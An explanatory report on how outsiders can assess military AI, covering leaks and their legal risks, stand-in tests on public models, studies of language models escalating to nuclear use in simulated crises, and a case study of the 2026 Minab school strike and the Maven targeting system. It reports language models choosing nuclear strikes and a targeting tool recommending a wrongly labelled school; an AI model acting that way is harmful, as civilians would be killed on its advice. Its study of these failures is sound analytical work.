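A claim can become exaggerated as it is repeated. B. described a 20-second review as his own practice. In the London Review essay, several "whistleblowers" say that commanders had as little as 20 seconds to sign off a bombing. The National lists a "20-second decision review" among the findings of its investigation, but its quoted source for the number is a think-tank analyst who says she had "heard" it. A researcher who counted these as three confirmations would be counting one officer three times and mistaking his own practice for official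 policy.

Sources may also lie. In the 2003 speech in which he showed the trucks at Taji, Colin Powell described Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Almost all the intelligence on them came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Most whistleblowers have a motive, which doesn't make their claims false but is a reason to look for evidence they could not have produced.

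### Legal risks and access to the Pentagon

A source can lose a job or a security clearance, or go to prison for years. In the United States, the Espionage Act punishes unauthorised disclosure of defence secrets, and defendants cannot argue that the public needed to know. In 2021 a court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a journalist secret documents on drone strikes. The documents showed that during five months of one operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets.

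US law protects service members and contractors' employees from reprisals if they report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but not if they give secrets to a journalist. People with classified evidence should use the official channels and consult a lawyer first, although the public may never learn what they reported. In Israel, describing military technology without government approval is a crime, according to the Post, and a military censor can block articles before publication. British secrecy law has no public-interest defence.

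Publishers in the United States have much stronger protection than their sources, but they still face some risk. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Washington Post reporter, Hannah Natanson, and took her devices while investigating a contractor over classified documents. If a reporter keeps a source's name on a laptop, seizing the laptop can expose the source even if the reporter never agrees to testify. Not recording the source's identity is safest, but this conflicts with the need to document where evidence came from. One compromise is to keep the identity on paper, apart from the notes, and use a code in everything else.

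The Pentagon made routine contact with reporters harder in autumn 2025. Its new press rules let officials treat a reporter who solicited unauthorised information, even if it was unclassified, as a security risk and withdraw the reporter's building pass. Nearly all the major news organisations, including Reuters, the Associated Press and Fox News, refused to sign the rules and handed in their passes in October. The New York Times sued in December.

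Leaks continued, with DefenseScoop obtaining the Maven memo in March 2026 and anonymous officials talking to reporters about the strike in Minab. But reporters may have lost more of their ability to check leaks than to obtain them. Without a pass, a reporter can't stop an officer in a corridor to ask whether a leaked memo is still current, and depends more on the press office. Chiulli's memo was about a month old when it became public, and according to the Army, much of it was out of date by then.

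## Testing public models and data as stand-ins for secret ones

Some military AI systems build on commercial models, public datasets or published code. Outsiders who can't access such a system can run a stand-in test, which uses a public model or dataset that resembles the secret one and doesn't require the Pentagon's permission.

Armed forces have practical reasons to build on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training). CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that the Pentagon can run such a model on its own secure machines and hire any competent company to maintain it. Outsiders can download the same weights and look for faults.

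### How to run the test

The tester first establishes how closely the public model is related to the secret one. The closest match is the same version of the same model, which a contract or court filing may identify. A different version from the same developer is a weaker match, and a model that only uses the same general method is weaker still.

The task should be close to what military users do, because something like a quiz on military history would reveal much less. If analysts use a language model to summarise reports, the tester could write fictional reports, plant a contradiction in them, and count how often the summaries leave it out.

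The tester then varies the conditions, such as the angle, weather and distance for a vision model, or the wording, order of options and any deadline for a language model. Language models also need repeated runs, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model recommends a strike in a fifth of its answers to a prompt, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. Asking 14 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

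The published result should give the exact version, the settings, the prompts and the date, since a closed model's performance can change over time. It should also list every known difference from the fielded system.

### The Zhousidun dataset

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came across a Chinese dataset uploaded to Roboflow, a website for sharing image data. It was called Zhousidun, or "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese name for the American Aegis system. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes 608 pictures, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with some Japanese, South Korean and other ships. Boxes on the pictures mark the ships' radars and missile launchers, which is unusual because academic researchers working on ship detection nearly always try to find whole ships.

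The account's name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but the researchers could not tell whether the dataset's creator was an academic, a navy scientist or a student hoping to impress an arms company.

They trained YOLOv8, a widely used vision model light enough for small drones, on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. Its mean average precision was 0.926. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, the share of real objects that the model finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are right, so the score does not mean that the model was right 92.6% of the time. A detection counts as right if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

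The test was also easy, because the 51 pictures came from the same kinds of sources as the training pictures, mainly media and military websites and Google Earth. The researchers reported the highest score the model reached during training, which may slightly overstate its performance.

A harder test used images of a computer-generated destroyer in a moderate sea, rendered from many angles. The score fell to 0.45. For every 100 radars and launchers in these images, the model found 26 and made about four false detections. From nearly overhead, where a satellite would be, it found only 18 and scored 0.34. A user could find more by accepting less certain detections, but would also get more false alarms. The model had trained on photographs, so some of the fall may be due to the computer graphics, and 0.45 does not measure how it would perform against a real ship.

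The study is good evidence that this kind of recognition is feasible and cheap. With free software and a few hundred pictures from the internet, a small team trained a model that could find a destroyer's radars in ordinary photographs. Gupta and colleagues thought no military was likely to field it as it was. They called it a great starting point and expected a small set of real-world images to turn it into a powerful detector, but did not test this.

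The study doesn't establish that the Chinese navy ever used the dataset, or that any Chinese weapon is designed to detect these parts of a ship. The researchers argue that YOLOv8 is a fair proxy because no state is likely to have better models than the public ones. Even if they are right, a Chinese military model could be far better than the Berkeley one if it were trained on better data. The researchers also write that data is increasingly the main difference between AI systems, and Chinese crews often sail close enough to American destroyers to photograph them. But a Chinese model might not exist at all, and the study supports only the claim that such a system could exist, which is a step below the lowest claim level.

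### Language models in simulated crises

Most published stand-in tests of language models for military use ask whether the models escalate conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study, now mainly of historical interest. It tested five models in simulated crises among eight invented countries, with one model controlling all eight in each game. A game lasted 14 simulated days, and each day every country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model from each of three starting points, 150 in all.

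Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over a game, even when the game began without a conflict. The four models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. These attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

A smaller study in February 2026 had more dramatic results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and none chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure, though the games with deadlines also had different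 scenarios.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule, under which accidents sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. This happened 46 times. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen less aggressive actions.

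The critique also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions, which headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) don't convey. Both percentages can be right, because even a long game counts towards the 95% if it includes one nuclear strike.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, report a different result from a game with different rules. The players in a border crisis set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The models found ways out of the crisis until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then the models used nuclear weapons. With only a few runs of each version, the researchers can't say which rule mattered, but they raise the possibility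 that earlier results came more from the design of the game than from the models. More runs of the same game would not resolve this, because every run would have the same bias. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest test so far, which used written scenarios instead of a game. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has itself developed language-model tools for the US government. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

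In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. The average share was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

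The inconsistency of the answers may matter more for military users. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than officials.

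### Playing a leader and advising one

In Payne's games and Rivera's, the model takes the place of a president. A military language model is more likely to summarise reports or draft options for an officer, who may ignore them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models but little about crises that people control. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the models learned from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Reddie helped write the Zhousidun study, so he does not oppose stand-in tests in general.

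Rivera and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that models were more likely to advise than to act alone, and that advising seemed safer, but warned that automation bias could leave the model in charge in practice. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, concedes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" but argues that models are starting to support human strategists and will soon play a part in combat decisions at lower levels.

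These are good reasons to study models' advice, but they don't show that a model's choices when playing a president predict its advice to a staff officer, or that the officer would follow that advice. The West Point cadets described earlier sometimes accepted bad advice, but they also rejected a lot of good advice.

Jensen and colleagues come closer to real use because they asked the models to recommend an action to a government, though only from a fixed list of options. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions.

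*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a more realistic task, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A good stand-in test would give this task to officers with and without the model, then compare the options they sent to their commander. None of these studies included human users.

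### Why the result may not carry over

A supplier may train the military version of a model differently from the public one or give it different safeguards. Rivera and colleagues showed how much such differences can matter by testing both the ordinary GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, a version without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear attacks, while the ordinary GPT-4 made none. A tester with only one of them would have badly misjudged the other.

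A model's instructions and settings also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, cut it by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result also means that outsiders who don't know the Pentagon's instructions can't predict how its model will behave. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

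The language of the prompt can change the result. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues, who cite the paper, tested only in English.

Suppliers may also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further, on classified data. A fielded system may retrieve secret documents before it answers. This could correct a weakness in the public model or add a new one, for instance if the documents are out of date. Outsiders can imitate retrieval with invented documents but can't reproduce the contents of the real ones. Trained operators may catch errors that a tester counts as failures. The public model may also be obsolete by the time the study appears. Newer versions have replaced Payne's three models, as he expected would happen shortly.

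### What a stand-in test can establish

With so many possible differences, a failure in the public model is modest evidence about the secret one. Suppose researchers think there is a 40% chance that a fielded system has a certain weakness. They estimate that the public model would show the weakness 80% of the time if the fielded system has it, and 50% of the time if the fielded system never had it or the supplier has fixed it. If the public model shows the weakness, their estimate for the fielded system rises to about 52%. If it doesn't, their estimate falls to about 21%, which is still far too high to certify a targeting system.

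Stand-in tests work better against sweeping claims. If a supplier said that today's leading language models always give the same advice when asked the same question, the 2026 benchmark would refute it. One clear counterexample disproves a claim that a class of models always or never does something, provided the tested model belongs to that class. The counterexample doesn't show whether the fielded system fails, or how often.

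Researchers can use such a result to ask officials how consistently a fielded model answers the same question. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed that the Pentagon had tests for new versions of Claude. Officials could ask a fielded model each of their test questions five times and publish how often all five answers agreed.

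## A full assessment: the Minab school strike and the Maven system

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. American forces used Maven throughout the campaign, so politicians and journalists soon asked whether AI had chosen the school. Outsiders have had to investigate without the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry.

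Other counts of the dead differ, mostly because they were made at different times. At the end of the first day, doctors at the local hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies. State media soon reported 168 deaths, and Iranian officials later said at least 175. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including an unborn child. The older figure of 168 is still used, partly because Iran's football team wore it on pins at the World Cup and its negotiators named themselves "Minab 168".

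Airwars (2026) looked for independent sources for each name and rebuilt family trees to link children with their relatives. It identified 157 people, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The UN mission reported identical numbers, possibly because it used the Airwars list, so the two counts may not be independent. An older passage further down the Airwars page still gives 152 dead, including 117 children, so anyone quoting the page should note which passage a number comes from.

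### What outsiders established by mid-March

Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike, and foreign reporters need official approval to work in the country. As of 9 March, AFP had been unable to reach the site, according to its *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). Journalists worked mainly from videos and satellite images.

On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, calling its weapons very inaccurate. The next day Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency uploaded a video of a missile hitting the naval base beside the school. The New York Times (2026) verified the video and identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) point out in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* that the United States is the only country in the war with Tomahawks. By 11 March several outlets had concluded that the evidence pointed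 to the United States, including TIME in *More Than 100 School Children Were Killed in Iran* (Wang and Hall, 2026).

The video shows a missile hitting the base, not the school, so investigators needed other evidence to link the two strikes. The Times used satellite images, social media posts and other videos to find that a precision strike had hit the school around the same time as the attacks on the base. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later.

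Two hits on one building within a minute are hard to explain as a stray missile from either side. They suggest that someone had designated the school as a target. The number of missiles is less certain than the UN mission's finding implies, because an Iranian education official described three attacks and the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

Satellite images also showed that walls had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Times noticed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that its walls had been painted blue and pink. The school also had a website. Outsiders could thus show within two weeks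 that the building had looked like a school for years, although this evidence didn't show which images American analysts had used.

### The early case against Claude

Many critics suspected that Claude, Anthropic's model, had played a part in the strike, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had peaked the day before and news reports had already linked Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. On 6 March a local news site, This Week in Worcester, reported that an AI program had flagged the school's position from old, archived intelligence, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* (2026). By 12 March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon with questions about the strike.

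Officials who spoke to The Times for its 11 March article gave the first detailed answer. The investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame, and the officials thought this unlikely. The Times itself describes Claude as helping Maven find points of interest for intelligence officers, without directly creating targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but the model did not draw up target lists. The source had an obvious interest in saying so. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that Claude had apparently played no decisive part.

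Other reporting describes a larger role for the model. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported for Military Times on the possible causes of the strike. The copy in Air Force Times describes Claude ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. A model could do both without creating a target, so this does not contradict The Times' description. But if Claude ranked the Minab site or summarised its file, it may have influenced the decision, and no public source shows whether it did.

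The figure of 1,000 targets made Claude's role seem clearer than it was. Livingstone cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure may be the number of targets hit, misreported as the number Claude suggested. A later headline in Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* (2026) raised the question of whether Grok, a rival model, had helped kill the children.

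### People and old data

On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had made the mistake. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed analysts for missing the changes in satellite images or failing to record them. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last day or two before the strike.

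Much of this account describes how the military normally chooses targets. The article describes what "would have" happened and says it was unclear whether anyone had requested an extra review of the images. It is good evidence about the usual procedure but weaker evidence about what happened to the Minab file. Even so, Livingstone wrote a week later that Semafor's sources had "confirmed" the view of Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker who blamed old data and had no inside knowledge of the strike.

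Officials briefed on the inquiry supplied more direct evidence of a database error. They told The Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, and that officers there had used this outdated information to create the coordinates. The inquiry had not yet established whether the agency held newer information, or why nobody had checked.

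Later reports filled part of this gap. In July the Associated Press published a reconstruction, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A US official told the AP that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets didn't know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 with a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

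The Los Angeles Times probably took its story from Bloomberg, because The Decoder quotes the intelligence agency's reply to Bloomberg and another summary credits Bloomberg with the same discovery. The Associated Press cited its own official, who may have drawn on the same inquiry. The three reports therefore count as one or two sources.

The age of the military's imagery mattered less than the failure to pass one analyst's correct identification of the school to the people who needed it. The Decoder cites a Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school had a visible play area by 2017, and the analyst recognised it in 2019, so a careful reviewer could probably have seen a school even in the old picture.

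There had been general warnings about such failures. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the programme in 2020. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list of protected sites was out of date and that cuts had halted the office's work on updating it. As a former employee, he has a stake in the argument. He was also describing the list as a whole, so his account doesn't show that anyone had raised the Minab school.

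### Could AI have prevented the strike?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared satellite images over time or searched the internet for the address. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder similarly propose checking targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person.

This might well have worked for Minab, where there was plenty of public evidence, but everyone making the argument already knew which building to look at. Suppose a military has 5,000 fixed targets, 50 of which are now civilian. A tool that flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the rest would produce 40 correct warnings and 495 false ones. At an hour per warning, one person would need about 13 weeks to check them all. The tool could still save many lives, but only if a headquarters had enough people to follow up its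 warnings.

Old data can also cause disasters without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab alongside American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. These cases make human error a plausible explanation for Minab, but they don't rule out that software contributed, since people can trust a software recommendation as readily as a map.

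### Bloomberg's September account

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended attacking it, among other sites, on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had reduced the time spent working on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

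*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, relays that commanders had received an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February, which left staff little time. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but according to the article it did not do so for Minab. The article also reports that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site and that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

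The word "recommended" could mean several things. Maven's image recognition might have labelled the building as military. The software might have ranked sites already in the database. Or an officer might have asked for all naval facilities in the area and received a list that included the school. Bloomberg's account fits the second or third possibility better, because the wrong label was already in the records. Nobody has reported that Maven's image recognition misread the school.

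If so, the September account is compatible with most of what officials said in March. People entered or kept the wrong label, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. But "humans, not AI" is too simple a summary, because the software may have moved the school up the list or made the old label look recently checked. It may also have made no difference, since the Guard's navy was a top target and planners might have chosen the compound anyway.

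The people who spoke to Bloomberg in September deserve more weight on this point than the officials who spoke to The Times in March. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in an inquiry that was nearly finished, while the officials had stressed that their findings were preliminary. However, Bloomberg's several sources all worked on the same inquiry, and some may have wanted to draw attention to the staff cuts.

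Maven's wide use in the campaign makes their account more plausible. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and links to a Reuters story as its source. That story's web address is dated 20 March, about three weeks into the war, so the total probably comes from somewhere else. "Supported" is also much broader than "recommended". A reader might have thought in August that there was an even chance that Maven had recommended the site. If they consider Bloomberg's report five times as likely if Maven did than if it didn't, they would now put the probability at about 83%.

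Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. According to Erfan, the company has since given Maven the ability to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a second Bloomberg report, mentions dozens of changes to Maven since the strike and stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets.

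These changes are fairly good evidence that the February version did not make such checks, or did not make them well. They aren't an admission of fault, because a sensible company would improve its product after a disaster whether or not the product had caused it. The new version still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

### How the claims about Maven became stronger

Some writers had treated Maven's involvement as fact long before September. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an April entry in the OECD's incident monitor labelled "AI generated", states that Maven's recommendations led to civilian casualties, including in the school bombing. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views, but readers may see only the organisation's name. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* likewise states that Maven generated the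 target.

Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* treats official silence as evidence that Maven was involved. No one would say whether it was, "which pretty much tells you right there that it was". But the Pentagon was declining to comment on almost everything about the strike, even whether the United States had carried it out. It would probably have said nothing about Maven whether or not the system was used, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence either way. Bloomberg's later report makes Maven's involvement more likely, but it doesn't strengthen the argument from silence.

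The phrase "Pentagon Blames AI" in Erfan's headline suggests an official finding, but the article cites anonymous officials who listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

### Grading the claims

In the table below, high confidence means a probability above about 90%, medium means 60% to 90%, and low means below 60%. The grades are judgements, and a reader who trusts anonymous officials less could lower several of them.

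| Claim | Main evidence | Independence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Tomahawks hit the school | Video of a Tomahawk at the base next door, satellite images, survivors, officials' preliminary finding | Good: Iranian, American and commercial origins | High |
| The target database listed the school as a military site | Officials' accounts to several outlets, images that show the label would have been wrong | Limited: most accounts go back to the Pentagon's inquiry | High |
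| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's sources, Maven's wide use in the campaign | Weak: several people, one inquiry, one outlet | Medium |
| Claude picked the school as a target | Early suspicion, against officials who thought new technology an unlikely cause and a source close to Anthropic who said Claude drew up no target lists | Weak: both replies come from interested parties | Low |
| A person approved the strike | Normal procedure, the Pentagon's statements, Bloomberg's account | Limited: no public log or named officer | High |
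| Over-reliance on Maven contributed to the strike | Bloomberg's sources on staff who trusted it too much | Weak: the same people as for the recommendation | Low |

The first claim has the best support, even though the US government has never formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In late June Trump still said "I don't think it was us" and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

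The database error explanation gets a high grade, despite the limited independence of its sources, because it fits the physical evidence well. Guided weapons hit the school along with buildings of the base it once belonged to, as one would expect if the military still considered it part of the base. The main alternative is that officers knew it was a school and attacked it anyway. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, namely an attack directed at a civilian building. But no official or leaked account suggests that the people who planned the strike knew about the pupils.

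Human approval gets a high grade only for the formal step. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He retired long before the war, so his opinion adds little to the Pentagon's description. Neither he nor the Pentagon has said what the officer saw or how long the decision took, so the claim that people had real control over the strike remains unproven.

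The low grade for over-reliance reflects two gaps in the evidence. Bloomberg's sources say that some staff trusted Maven too much, but it is unclear from the summaries whether those staff handled the Minab file. Even if they did, they might have made the same mistake with a printed list. Automation bias would be a natural explanation, but showing it requires evidence that people would have checked more carefully without the software.

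The low grade for Claude doesn't mean the model had no part. It might, for example, have summarised a document on the compound without anyone outside the system knowing.

### The figure of 60%

The Air Force Times copy of Livingstone's article says that Maven identifies objects with "roughly 60% accuracy overall", compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures seem to show how reliable Maven is, and in an article about the school, they look like an explanation of the strike.

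The Bloomberg report appeared in February 2024, two years before the war. An article on Nordot describes its figures more narrowly. It says soldiers using various kinds of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and dropped to 30% in snow. On this account, the test was about tanks and did not involve Iran or buildings.

According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the report opened with a summer 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system alerted a rocket launcher. The soldiers belonged to the XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon (Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The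 percentages may come from this corps' tests, but the summaries omit which test produced them, its date and the number of images used.

As writers repeated the figure, they dropped or changed its conditions:

| Detail | Summary of the 2024 report | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What Maven had to identify | A tank | Objects "overall" |
| Who achieved 84% | Soldiers | Human analysts |
| Where accuracy fell to about 30% | Snow | Bad weather or poor visibility |

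Airwars's article on the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi instead links a fall below 30% to deserts. Airwars may have had a separate figure for deserts, or the condition may have changed again in the retelling.

Even for tanks, the meaning of 60% is unclear. If Maven found 60 of 100 tanks and also put five boxes around other things, 92% of its boxes would be right. If it put 60 boxes around other things, only half would be right. The figure also describes the software alone, but soldiers are supposed to use it alongside their own judgement. If soldiers missed 16% of tanks and Maven missed 40%, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same tank only 6.4% of the time. In practice, a well-hidden tank is hard for both to find, so they would both miss the same tank more often than that.

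Maven also has no single accuracy rate. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an earlier algorithm from the project identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017. The two figures don't show that Maven got worse, because the tasks and images were different. Livingstone's article also mentions an experimental Air Force targeting program that, in 2021, was right about 25% of the time while rating its own confidence at 90%. A hurried reader could easily attribute that figure to Maven, but it comes from a different system.

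None of these rates explains the Minab strike. As far as outsiders know, the military already had the building in a database with the wrong label, so Maven didn't need to recognise it in an image. A model that identified every tank correctly could still have recommended the school as a target. It would also be wrong to multiply the first day's 1,000 targets by 40% and conclude that 400 were mistakes. The relevant rate would be the share of Maven's recommendations that relied on outdated records, which nobody has published.

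### The unpublished inquiry and the records that matter

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article, citing CNN, also says the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By early July investigators had finished much of the work and Central Command was reviewing the findings. On 13 July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

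In October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to say by the 26th when the findings would be released. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. A month after the elections, the findings still don't appear to be public. The delay suggests that officials expect the findings to be embarrassing, but it doesn't favour one explanation over another, because bad data, staff cuts and misplaced trust in software would all be embarrassing.

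If the Pentagon does publish, it may release only a summary. Researchers and members of Congress should therefore ask for particular records, or for answers drawn from them:

| Open question | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Why did the database still have the wrong label? | The entry's full history, with the date and author of each review and the images they used |
| Did Maven recommend the site, and on what basis? | Maven's log for the site, its software version and the data behind the recommendation |
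| Did Claude have any part? | The prompts and answers that mention the site or its file |
| What did the human review involve? | The approval record, with times, and any request for the optional vetting of the intelligence |
| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Time spent on each target that day, the targets they refused, and the interviews with operators |

Anthropic could not supply the prompts because it had no access to what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so the Pentagon would have to search its own systems. Researchers also cannot assume that every record exists. The military told Airwars it had no way of knowing whether AI had contributed to a particular 2024 strike, and it may have kept equally poor records two years later. For Minab, however, Bloomberg's sources described a recommendation, so the investigators must have had either a log or witnesses who remembered it.

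The vetting record could be especially revealing. Vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and commanders can choose whether to request it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Minab strike. If vetting missed the school, the human safeguard failed. If nobody requested vetting, investigators could ask whether Maven's recommendation had made it seem unnecessary.

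A controlled test could address over-reliance more directly. Officers who had not worked on the Iran campaign would review old target files, some of which described buildings that had since become schools or clinics. Half the officers would see Maven's recommendations, and both groups would have the same amount of time. If the officers who saw the recommendations missed many more of the changed buildings, over-reliance would become a much better explanation for the Minab strike. The Pentagon could publish the results without identifying any real target.

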